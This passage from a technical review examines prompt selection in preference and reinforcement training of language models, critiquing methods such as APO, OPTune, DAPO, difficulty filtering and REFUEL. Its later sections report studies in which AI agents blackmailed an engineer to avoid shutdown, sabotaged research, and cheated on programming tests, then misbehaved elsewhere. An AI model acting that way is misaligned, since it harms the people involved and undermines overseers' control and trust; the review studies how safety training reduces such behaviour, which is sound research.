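In their main experiment, the researchers used a strong reward model in place of human judgement to supply the "true" reward. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several other reward models. One of these ranked all responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models, including one that had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of the policy's own response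 pairs correctly. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. The experiment shows that low variance slows preference training, but because it changed the reward model and kept the prompts fixed, it didn't test whether choosing high-variance prompts speeds training up.

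### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method of Das and colleagues, selects prompts for training the reward model, and it is their answer to the theorem that random sampling can miss a rare but important prompt. Let $z$ again be the difference between the features of two responses. The practical version of APO measures the uncertainty of a comparison as

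$$b(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A comparison is uncertain if its features point in a direction that few earlier ones covered. APO sends the most uncertain comparisons to the labeller, updates $V$ and the reward model, and repeats.

The theorem's example has one odd prompt among many ordinary ones. With $\lambda = 1$, one label on an ordinary prompt lowers the uncertainty of all ordinary prompts from 1 to 0.71, but lowers the odd prompt's only to 0.94. APO therefore labels the odd prompt second at the latest.

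The version that Das and colleagues analyse in theory also weights each past comparison by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Close comparisons get the most weight, even though, by the measure above, their labels carry the fewest bits about which response is better. This is because the weight measures how much a label reveals about the size of the reward gap, and a label that was nearly certain in advance reveals little about that.

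The practical version of APO chooses among stored pairs, so it needs no extra responses, and it computes each pair's features only once. Das and colleagues first tested it with GPT-2 on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with the reward model from APO's 10% won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against a policy trained with the one from the random 40%.

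Das and colleagues found the same 60:40 result with Gemma-2b, a model of about 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, this time with 2,000 comparisons for each method. However, the design favoured APO. Pairs whose rewards differed by less than one point made up 56% of the training set, compared with 43% of the source data. The researchers chose this mix because careful selection matters more when more pairs are this close. They also used the same reward model to sort the pairs and to judge the final responses.

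### Fresh responses only for low-scoring prompts

In online DPO, the policy has to generate new responses in every round, which is slow. In the set-up used in *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. To reduce generation, OPTune ranks the prompts by reward after each round and generates new responses only for the lowest-ranked share, $\rho$. The other prompts stay in the training set with their old responses. The prompt set is therefore static, and OPTune selects only which responses to renew.

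Reselecting prompts reduces the number of samples needed. The time shares imply that training should run 1.27 times as fast with $\rho = 0.7$ and 1.56 times as fast with $\rho = 0.5$, matching the speed-ups Chen and colleagues report.

The justification for the ranking is a measurement from an ordinary run, in which the lower-ranked half of the prompts supplied 68.6% of the next round's gain in reward. Part of this gain may not come from learning. A prompt can rank low because its sampled responses happened to be poor, and new responses would then score higher on average even if the policy hadn't changed.

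Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on 48,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on preferences. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Share of prompts with new responses | Lowest-scoring prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.63% | 15.28% |
| 70% | 16.45% | 15.39% |
| 100% | 15.43% | 15.43% |

OPTune's margins over random selection are 0.35 and 1.06 points on 805 test prompts, small enough to be chance. On a separate set of 300 prompts, OPTune was clearly better than random selection, and human raters preferred its responses 24% of the time, preferred those from random selection 15% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. OPTune's average over four standard benchmarks was lower than random selection's at 50% and higher at 70%. The experiments give better evidence that OPTune saves time than that its ranking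 rule helps.

The rule also has two theoretical weaknesses. First, Bradley-Terry comparisons only determine scores relative to other responses to the same prompt, so a low score may reflect the prompt instead of the response. Second, a prompt that no response can satisfy stays at the bottom of the ranking and receives new responses every round, much as it would dominate the worst-case rule.

### Discarding prompts whose scores all agree

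*DAPO* addresses saturation with dynamic sampling. The program draws problems, samples 16 responses to each, discards every problem whose responses are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch holds 512 problems. If a share $u$ of the problems is discarded, filling the batch takes $1/(1-u)$ times as many responses. At $u = 0.5$, it takes 16,384 responses instead of 8,192.

The gain came from an experiment that added changes one at a time to the training of a model with 32 billion parameters. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that the model attempted 32 times each. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, a gain equivalent to between two and three problems. Because dynamic sampling came last, we don't know how much it would have added on its own.

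A problem with uniform scores contributes nothing to the update whether or not dynamic sampling discards it, at least in DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Dynamic sampling therefore leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes the update larger and less noisy, as it would be in a plain run with a bigger batch. A fair comparison would allow the plain run as many sampled responses as the run with dynamic sampling. *DAPO* reports that its system reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, and argues that the extra samples need not add much time because each batch has to wait for its longest responses anyway. Where there is a KL penalty, discarding a prompt also removes its penalty, so nothing holds the policy near the reference model on that prompt.

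In another experiment, reported in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with eight responses per prompt improved the training objective but not task accuracy, and each step required more sampling. The paper's explanation is that the rule can remove correct responses and leave only worse ones. DAPO's rule removes whole prompts, so this explanation would apply only to a different implementation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the eight-point gain will carry over to other set-ups.

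*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the fixed group size because it leads the program to discard many hard problems that the policy can sometimes solve. At a success rate of 5%, all 16 responses have the same outcome 44% of the time, while all 64 responses do so less than 4% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of responses by prompt. This can keep a hard problem from being discarded, but it requires generating more responses for that problem.

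A more recent variant, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), keeps dynamic sampling and increases the advantage of correct responses to hard problems. GRPO's formula already gives a single success among 16 responses an advantage of 3.9. Increasing it further helps if the success reflects sound reasoning, but it also reinforces lucky guesses that end in the right number.

### Keeping problems of medium difficulty

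A stricter filter also discards problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) sample 16 responses to each problem from the current policy and keep the problem if its success rate lies between two thresholds. They repeat this until the batch is full, then use the same responses to update the policy.

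Their theoretical argument concerns the KL divergence between the starting policy and $\pi^*$, the best policy for the prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards this is

$$\log\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

Bae and colleagues state that the divergence is always at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which would favour problems with $p = 0.5$. This bound does not hold in general. At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The two agree closely only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is greatest for problems with a success rate of about 10%, since the policy has to change more on harder problems. The slope $p(1-p)$ is a better argument for medium difficulty, because it describes how much the policy can learn in the next step.

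The experiments do not depend on the bound. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. For illustration, the last column of the table gives the number of problems the program must sample for each one it keeps, assuming success rates in the pool are evenly spread from 0 to 1.

| Success rates kept | Average accuracy | Problems sampled per problem kept |
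|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 1.0 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | 1.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | 5.7 |

The strictest filter passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates and in less time, but the extra sampling made its full run longer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only prompts with success rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average score from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points is on one benchmark and is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, and plain GRPO accounts for seven of those points.

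One-sided filters suggest how much of this could be chance. Discarding only the all-wrong problems gave 24.9%, discarding only the all-right ones gave 24.2%, and discarding both gave 27.3%. All three filters remove only problems that could not have taught the policy anything about correctness, yet the results differ by about three points. Bae and colleagues also rewarded format and language, which may account for some of the difference. The rise across the table as the filter tightens is better evidence than any single comparison.

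The results for DAPO and difficulty filtering all come from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Only APO and OPTune used preferences or rewards learned from them. A difficulty filter for preference training would need a different rule, because a reward model gives no success rate and rarely gives two responses the same score. Bae and colleagues show that if the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the divergence is exactly $s^2/2\beta^2$. This is a reason to rank prompts by variance, though they did not test this ranking.

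### Ratings that go out of date

A developer could avoid the extra sampling by rating every problem once before training. Bae and colleagues tried this with the 0.2 to 0.8 filter. When the starting model supplied the ratings, the average was 26.3%, the same as with no filter. Ratings from a stronger outside model gave 28.4%, and ratings updated as the policy changed gave 29.8%. A problem's success rate may rise from 50% at the start to nearly 95% later, and a fixed rating would keep that problem in the training set while leaving out harder ones that have since become useful.

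Old scores can also hide forgetting. In OPTune, a high-ranked prompt keeps its stored responses and their scores. If training on other prompts makes the policy worse at this one, the stored score does not change, so the decline does not trigger new responses. DAPO avoids this by sampling new responses each time it draws a problem.

### Noise that looks like signal

High variance may come from the reward itself. If a judge passes or fails responses with equal probability, $p$ is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, however well the policy answers. Such prompts never saturate, so they make up a growing share of the prompts that look useful as the policy learns the others.

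Suppose 10% of the prompts in a pool have random rewards, 10% have a real success rate of 50%, and 80% have a success rate of 99%. With eight responses per prompt, dynamic sampling keeps nearly all of the first two groups and 8% of the third, so prompts with random rewards make up 38% of the batch and mostly add noise to the update. A reward with a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, is worse because it keeps pushing the policy in the same wrong direction.

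In 2025 experiments with publicly available reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest variance for every starting policy also produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not give the highest true reward. No comparable test has varied the prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. A second, independent judge could show which prompts have scores that vary for no good reason, though this would add work to the selection process.

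### When the pool runs out

Reselection takes more computation as more of the pool saturates. If every problem had a success rate of 99%, dynamic sampling with 16 responses would need about seven problems for each one it kept. At 99.9% it would need about 63, and the program would discard nearly all the responses the policy generated. Lowering the standard for keeping a problem would not help, because the few failures left may be slips or errors in the answer key.

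At the other end, the policy never solves some problems. Drawing more samples helps if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, but is impractical if it succeeds once in a million. The policy then needs example answers or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Reselection cannot supply those easier problems if the pool doesn't contain them. Ye and colleagues also tested a version of eva that only selects prompts, and it has the same limit.

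## When does a more capable model meet situations that its training prompts left out?

As a policy improves, the turns it writes become less like those stored in its training conversations, so history mismatch grows. Greater capability also changes what people use models for. Once a model can handle tools, developers give it whole tasks, and a prompt set written for chat may not include any. This coverage gap would remain even if every stored history matched what the policy would write.

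### How small differences grow over a conversation

The simplest way to train on a long conversation is to treat everything before the last assistant turn as the prompt and train only on that turn. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the original DPO paper handled Anthropic's dialogue data this way.

The resulting mismatch matters more in long conversations, as a toy example shows. Suppose the policy makes a mistake in 1% of turns as long as the conversation resembles its training data. In one case it recovers on the next turn, while in the other the mistake leads to a kind of history it never saw in training, and every later turn goes wrong too.

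| Length of conversation | Average bad turns if it recovers | Average bad turns if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 turns | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 turns | 0.5 | 10.9 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 turns doubles the bad turns in the middle column and nearly quadruples them in the last column. This is the classic result on imitation learning, which *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) restates. In the worst case, the error of a learner trained only on an expert's histories grows with the square of the number of steps. If the learner trains on histories it reaches itself, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

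*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a similar bound for dialogue. Let $\pi'$ be the model that wrote the stored conversations, $\pi$ the trained policy, $H$ the number of turns, $J$ the expected total reward over a conversation and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward possible in one turn. Let $\varepsilon_t$ measure how differently the two models respond at turn $t$: take the gap between the probabilities they give to each response, add up the gaps, and average over the stored histories. Then

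$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H - t)\,\varepsilon_t$$

A difference at turn $t$ stays in the history for every later turn, so it can affect the reward in all $H - t$ remaining turns. If $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon$ at every turn, the right-hand side is $15\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$ for five turns and $55\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$ for ten.

The theorem does not prove the paper's claim that dialogue quality degrades quadratically. The bound limits how far apart the two models' rewards can be, in either direction. Preference training is supposed to move the policy away from the model that wrote the data, so a large $\varepsilon$ may mean that the policy has improved. The quadratic growth also comes from adding up rewards over turns. When only the final result earns a reward, as in the paper's experiments, the same steps give $R_{\max}\sum_t \varepsilon_t$, which for ten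 turns is $10\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$ instead of $55\,\varepsilon R_{\max}$.

The bound shows that the further a policy moves from the model that wrote the stored conversations, the less those conversations guarantee about its behaviour. Only experiments can show whether the policy actually does worse, because that depends on how well it handles unfamiliar conversation histories.

### REFUEL: training on the policy's own conversations

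Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, replaces stored conversation histories with new ones. The training program takes an opening message from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and picks a conversation length of up to five turns and one turn $h$ within it. The current policy then talks to a user simulated by Llama-3.1-70B until the conversation ends. The program goes back to turn $h$, has the policy write another response, and continues the conversation from there to its end.

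A reward model scores both complete conversations. They are identical up to turn $h$, so the difference between their scores is, on average, the difference in value between the two responses at that turn, including their effects on everything that follows. The policy then learns by minimising

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^2$$

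where $s$ is the conversation up to turn $h$, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two conversations, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. The algebra follows that of DPO, but REFUEL uses the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign.

The opening messages still come from a fixed list, but all later prompts are new in each round. Training therefore requires more compute. For a five-turn conversation with $h = 3$, the policy writes eight responses and the simulated user writes six messages, while training on the last turn of a stored conversation takes two responses and no simulated user.

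To isolate the effect of conversation histories, Gao and colleagues varied the source of the histories separately from the turns they trained on. The table shows their results for four versions of one family of methods, all using the same kind of loss and fresh responses from the current policy. The starting model was Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's turns with the starting model's in 500 test conversations.

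| Histories in training | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The policy's own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Stored | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own (REFUEL) | Any turn | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Switching to the policy's own histories raised the average win rate by about 2.5 points in each pair of rows. The win rate fell in both pairs at turn one, where there is no history, and hardly changed at turn two. The gains came at turns three to five, growing at every turn with last-turn training and peaking at 6.2 points at turn four with training on any turn. Gains that appear only later in the conversation are what one would expect if history mismatch were the cause. Using stored responses as well as stored histories lowered the average further,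 to 46.7% with last-turn training.

With 500 test conversations, chance moves a win rate by about two points either way, so the four-point difference at turn five between the lower two rows could be luck. The 9.4-point difference between the upper two rows is probably too large to be luck. When only the last turn was trained, using the policy's own histories also improved two other algorithms, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called RLOO, by an average of 2.0 and 3.7 points respectively. But RLOO did even better with stored histories when it trained on any turn, which goes against Gao and colleagues' claim that methods using the policy's own histories consistently do better. How a method assigns credit to earlier turns seems to matter about as much as where the histories come from.

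Gao and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. The evidence comes from turns four and five, where the smaller model led by 4.2 and 3.2 points. Over all five turns, the larger model was ahead, with 61.2%.

The same simulated user appeared in training and testing, so policies trained on their own conversations had also adapted to the test user. A second experiment removes this advantage by taking the user's messages from existing datasets in a fixed order, whatever the policy answers. On Anthropic's dialogue data, training on the policy's own histories raised the win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% when only the last turn was trained, and REFUEL reached 82.8%. On UltraInteract, the figures were 70.4%, 73.4% and 79.6%. Training on own histories still helps, but the gain is small for last-turn training. Fixed messages are also artificial,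 since the user may say "no, I meant the other file" after the policy has opened the right one.

Even REFUEL's theoretical guarantee depends on coverage. It compares the trained policy with any better policy whose histories the training policy also reaches, and it uses the largest ratio of how often the better policy reaches a history to how often the training policy does. As with the ratio $P(x)/D(x)$ for single prompts, the guarantee does not apply if the better policy would reach a history that the training policy never reaches. A weak policy's own conversations can therefore also leave out situations that a stronger policy would meet.

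### Simulated users bring their own mismatch

Methods like REFUEL depend on a model that plays the user, because a real person can't take part in every training conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proves a second bound of the same form as the first, with $\varepsilon_t$ replaced by the difference between the simulated user's replies and a real user's. The simulated user's errors can build up over turns, as the policy's can.

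The paper's experiments show how this can go wrong. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics conversations and document editing. The mathematics score is the share of correct final answers, and the editing score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text.

| Training | Mathematics | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
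| Own histories, simulator without special training | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Own histories, trained simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

With the untrained simulator, mathematics accuracy improved by 4.3 points over stored histories, although its standard deviation over three runs was 3.4 points. Editing fell by 7.7 points, far more than the variation between runs, and ended below the model's score before training.

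The paper's explanation is that the simulator was sycophantic and accepted poor edits, which the policy learned to exploit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward depended only on the final document, so pleasing the simulator did not directly increase it. The paper also reports that the simulator could see the correct answer and sometimes revealed it too early. This fault fits better, because a policy could then score well by waiting for hints. A simulated user that never objects also gives the policy no practice in repairing bad edits.

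The remedy was to train the simulator on the user's side of 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had played the user in those conversations, although the paper calls the training alignment with human behaviour. The results therefore show that a small simulator becomes more useful when it imitates a larger one, but not that either behaves like a person.

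### Longer histories in agentic tasks

History mismatch is much greater in an agentic task than in a five-turn chat. An agent that fixes a software bug searches files, runs tests and edits code, and each result becomes part of the prompt for its next action. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies such tasks, which can take up to 80 turns.

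Lauffer and colleagues first measured the mismatch between two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the stronger expert model whose successful work they had trained on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran all three models 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. So the students' histories drifted away from the expert's even after training to imitate it. However, the test covered only ten problems, and a different history isn't necessarily worse.

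Their training method tests whether the drift matters. The student starts each task, the expert takes over at a random turn, and the researchers keep the attempt if the final code passes the tests. The student then trains only on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns included in the prompt.

Before training, the larger student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. After training on 3,000 complete expert attempts, it solved 36.0%. Replacing about a third of those with attempts that the student had begun raised this to 40.0%, or 20 more problems. In that run, the student's own turns served only as context. When the student also trained on those turns, it solved only 31.8%, although every attempt had ended in success.

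If the method works by repairing history mismatch, the timing of the handover should matter too. The results weakly support this. Takeovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, and the difference between the highest and lowest scores is eight problems.

Li and colleagues revived an older algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) for similar work. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or a stronger teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training progresses. The student learns from the teacher's response at every turn, including those where the student acts. On SWE-bench Verified, students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 27.3% and 29.8%, which is 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best competing method.

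The best competitor, on-policy distillation, also trains on the student's own histories, so these margins do not measure how much history mismatch hurts performance. Li and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over it to the teacher's interventions. A weak student fails early, so its own attempts contain few examples of the later stages of a task, and a teacher who steps in can reach those stages. This is the same coverage problem as in REFUEL's guarantee, and mixing student and teacher histories addresses it better than using the student's alone.

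Both studies of software agents used supervised training on a stronger model's responses. Preference training would have to learn from the same histories, but these experiments do not show how much it would gain from them.

### Chat training for a model that uses tools

Some gaps in the prompts are unrelated to who wrote the earlier turns. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language models from several companies worked as autonomous agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment.

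Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem largely to the prompts used in safety training. Nearly all the environments that taught Claude 4 to avoid causing harm were chats with a user, without tool calls. According to the researchers, this had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but the models were now doing other work.

Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether safety training might have rewarded the bad behaviour by accident, or whether the behaviour might have come from training on other skills. They favour a gap in safety training as the explanation because a model seems to fall back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training offers no guidance. That includes stories in which AI systems turn against people.

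One test changed the AI's name in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. Misbehaviour was significantly more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, although it was still frequent with Claude's own name. This suggests that the good behaviour learned in safety training depended partly on the model playing the character called Claude, rather than on the choice it faced. The test doesn't show that the lack of tools in the training prompts caused the misbehaviour, since the model was acting as an agent under every name.

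They also tried to change those expectations without adding safety prompts. They trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. After the same general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. This supports the idea that the model was falling back on pretraining, and shows that developers can change what it falls back on without adding more prompts.

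The case against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which would be odd if that training were causing the bad behaviour. But the runs they describe used only environments aimed at harmlessness. The runs are evidence that safety training wasn't rewarding bad behaviour, but they provide little evidence about training on other skills, such as coding.

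Training on coding can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Making the safety prompts more diverse was one of the remedies that worked.

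This is more direct evidence of a coverage gap than the test with names, because the researchers knew where the misbehaviour came from and could see where chat training removed it and where it didn't. However, they had deliberately given the model knowledge of the cheats. A replication with open models produced cheating reliably but wider misbehaviour only inconsistently. It didn't add chat-based safety training afterwards, so it doesn't test the finding about agentic tasks.

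### Adding prompts that resemble the test

If the training prompts lack agentic dilemmas, developers can add some. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, called honeypots, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on selected responses and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

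| Supervised training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, with responses that avoid the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with responses that also explain the ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

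The first honeypot set closed the gap in the most literal way. Every example showed the model resisting a temptation very like the ones in the test, yet the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. (Selecting responses with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, because it judged these scenarios poorly.)

The researchers then generated new responses with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethical problem instead of only avoiding the bad option, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The prompts were of the same kind as before, so most of the improvement came from the responses. Comparisons with sets of exactly 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the size of the sets is an unlikely explanation.

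### Advice in chat as a substitute

The most surprising result is that the data in the last row of the table worked as well against misbehaviour in agents as a honeypot set 28 times its size. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude what to do. In one example, a power company's security architect wants to let automated defences act with less human approval. Claude takes no action itself and uses no tools, so the data should work poorly against such misbehaviour if training prompts need to match the situations where the model is used.

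Training on advice also appeared to generalise better. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour among the experimental models, including those trained on either size of honeypot set. Users' dilemmas and agents' dilemmas evidently have enough in common for the model to apply what it learned from one to the other. The toy model with one shared parameter would predict this if the same value of $\theta$ were right for both kinds of prompt.

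The factor of 28 doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the responses were also prepared differently. For the advice data, Claude wrote each response with an added instruction and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Training on honeypot responses written with added instructions had lowered the rate to about 3% without rewriting, but with a much larger dataset. When the researchers kept the rewriting but left out the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

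So the advice experiment is strong evidence that prompts don't need to look like the test, but weak evidence that advice prompts are better than honeypots when the responses are equally good. A fair comparison would rewrite both kinds of response in the same way and use equal amounts of data.

Kutasov and colleagues used supervised training for these comparisons because it was quicker to repeat. They state that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but the figures above don't cover reinforcement learning. Anthropic built the models, wrote the constitution and designed the tests, and its researchers warn that other laboratories may get different results.

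### Tools that nobody needs

One experiment used reinforcement learning and changed only the prompts around a user's request. The original environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model, with a short system prompt or none. For some environments, the researchers added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, such as one describing circumstances in which helping might be acceptable. The tools were never useful for answering the user's message.

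Models trained on a mixture that included these altered prompts improved faster on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" when they present the result, which is a safer description than the claim in their introduction that the change substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

This is the cleanest evidence in the study that prompts matter, since the requests and the training method stayed the same. It doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts. Either could have helped by making the training prompts more like an agent's, or by showing the model that it should refuse the same request in many settings. In the second case, other kinds of variety might have worked as well as tools.

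The altered environments and the advice data could both be part of a static set, so none of the experiments required prompts that change in response to the policy during a run. But developers did need a way to notice that the old set no longer covered the model's work. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that assessment revealed agentic misalignment.

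### Why training on the test's own prompts is dangerous

Training on the prompts from a test can hide the gap that the test revealed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases in each of ten kinds of dilemma, and a developer tests only one kind. The result, 20%, is a good estimate for all ten. If the developer then trains on prompts copied from that test until the rate reaches zero, and the other nine kinds don't change, the test now gives 0% while the true average across all ten is still 18%.

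Training on honeypots reduced misbehaviour in tests that resembled them, but not on the measures that Kutasov and colleagues had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training prompts, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on honeypots.

The researchers support training on prompts like those in a test when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular trick, because the test then covers nearly everything that needs fixing. But blackmail in a fictional company matters mainly as a sign of how the model behaves in other situations, so removing only that behaviour achieves little.

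Keeping test prompts out of the fine-tuning data may not prevent a model from seeing the test scenario, because descriptions of published scenarios can enter the pretraining data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues therefore chose to experiment on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published its study of agentic misalignment.

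## What do experiments show about which prompts to train on?

To find out how much the prompts matter, researchers need to train the same starting model in the same way on different prompt sets. Only a few preference-training experiments come close to this. They compare real prompts with synthetic ones, large sets with small ones, and prompts that the policy answers well with those it answers badly.

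### Prompts from users and prompts from a model

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to varying only the prompts. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers, in two separate runs, one on prompts from real conversations (the LMSYS-1M collection) and the other on synthetic prompts. For each prompt, the starting model wrote several responses, a much larger reward model scored them, and the best response was paired with a random one for training. The loss appears to be DPO's, because the results for user prompts match those the paper reports elsewhere for DPO.

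The reward model used in training also served as the true judge in the test, where it compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

| Training prompts | Win rate on held-out user prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From users | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals over three runs. Training on user prompts gave better results on new prompts from the same collection, and training on synthetic prompts gave slightly better results on AlpacaEval. The user prompts' lead is clear by win rate but within the margin of error by average reward, while the synthetic prompts' lead is clear only by average reward. Scores on MT-Bench, a third test, fluctuated too much during training to show a difference.

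The setup also favored the user prompts. The starting model's supervised training had used other prompts from the same collection, and the researchers chose settings and checkpoints by their results on a further sample of it. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that prompts from the deployment distribution help on that distribution, but not that real prompts are better in general.

Both runs gained about 20 points over the starting level of 50%, and the source of the prompts changed that gain by only two or three points. In a separate comparison of online training on user prompts, Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model learned from the preference data, and the win rate on held-out user prompts fell from 78.6% to 57.3%.

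### Adding more prompts

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), an early study of prompt quantity, Hou, Du and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts and tested it along the way. Scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the reward kept climbing. They concluded that adding more prompts helps little. However, the model had already been trained on the earlier prompts when it reached the later ones. Without a second run that kept reusing the early prompts, we can't tell whether the new prompts were of little use or whether the model had already gained most of what it could from this reward model.

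More responses per prompt also helped only up to a point, with the largest gains between one and four responses. With the smaller of two reward models, four responses per prompt raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3%, and 16 responses raised it to 53.0%.

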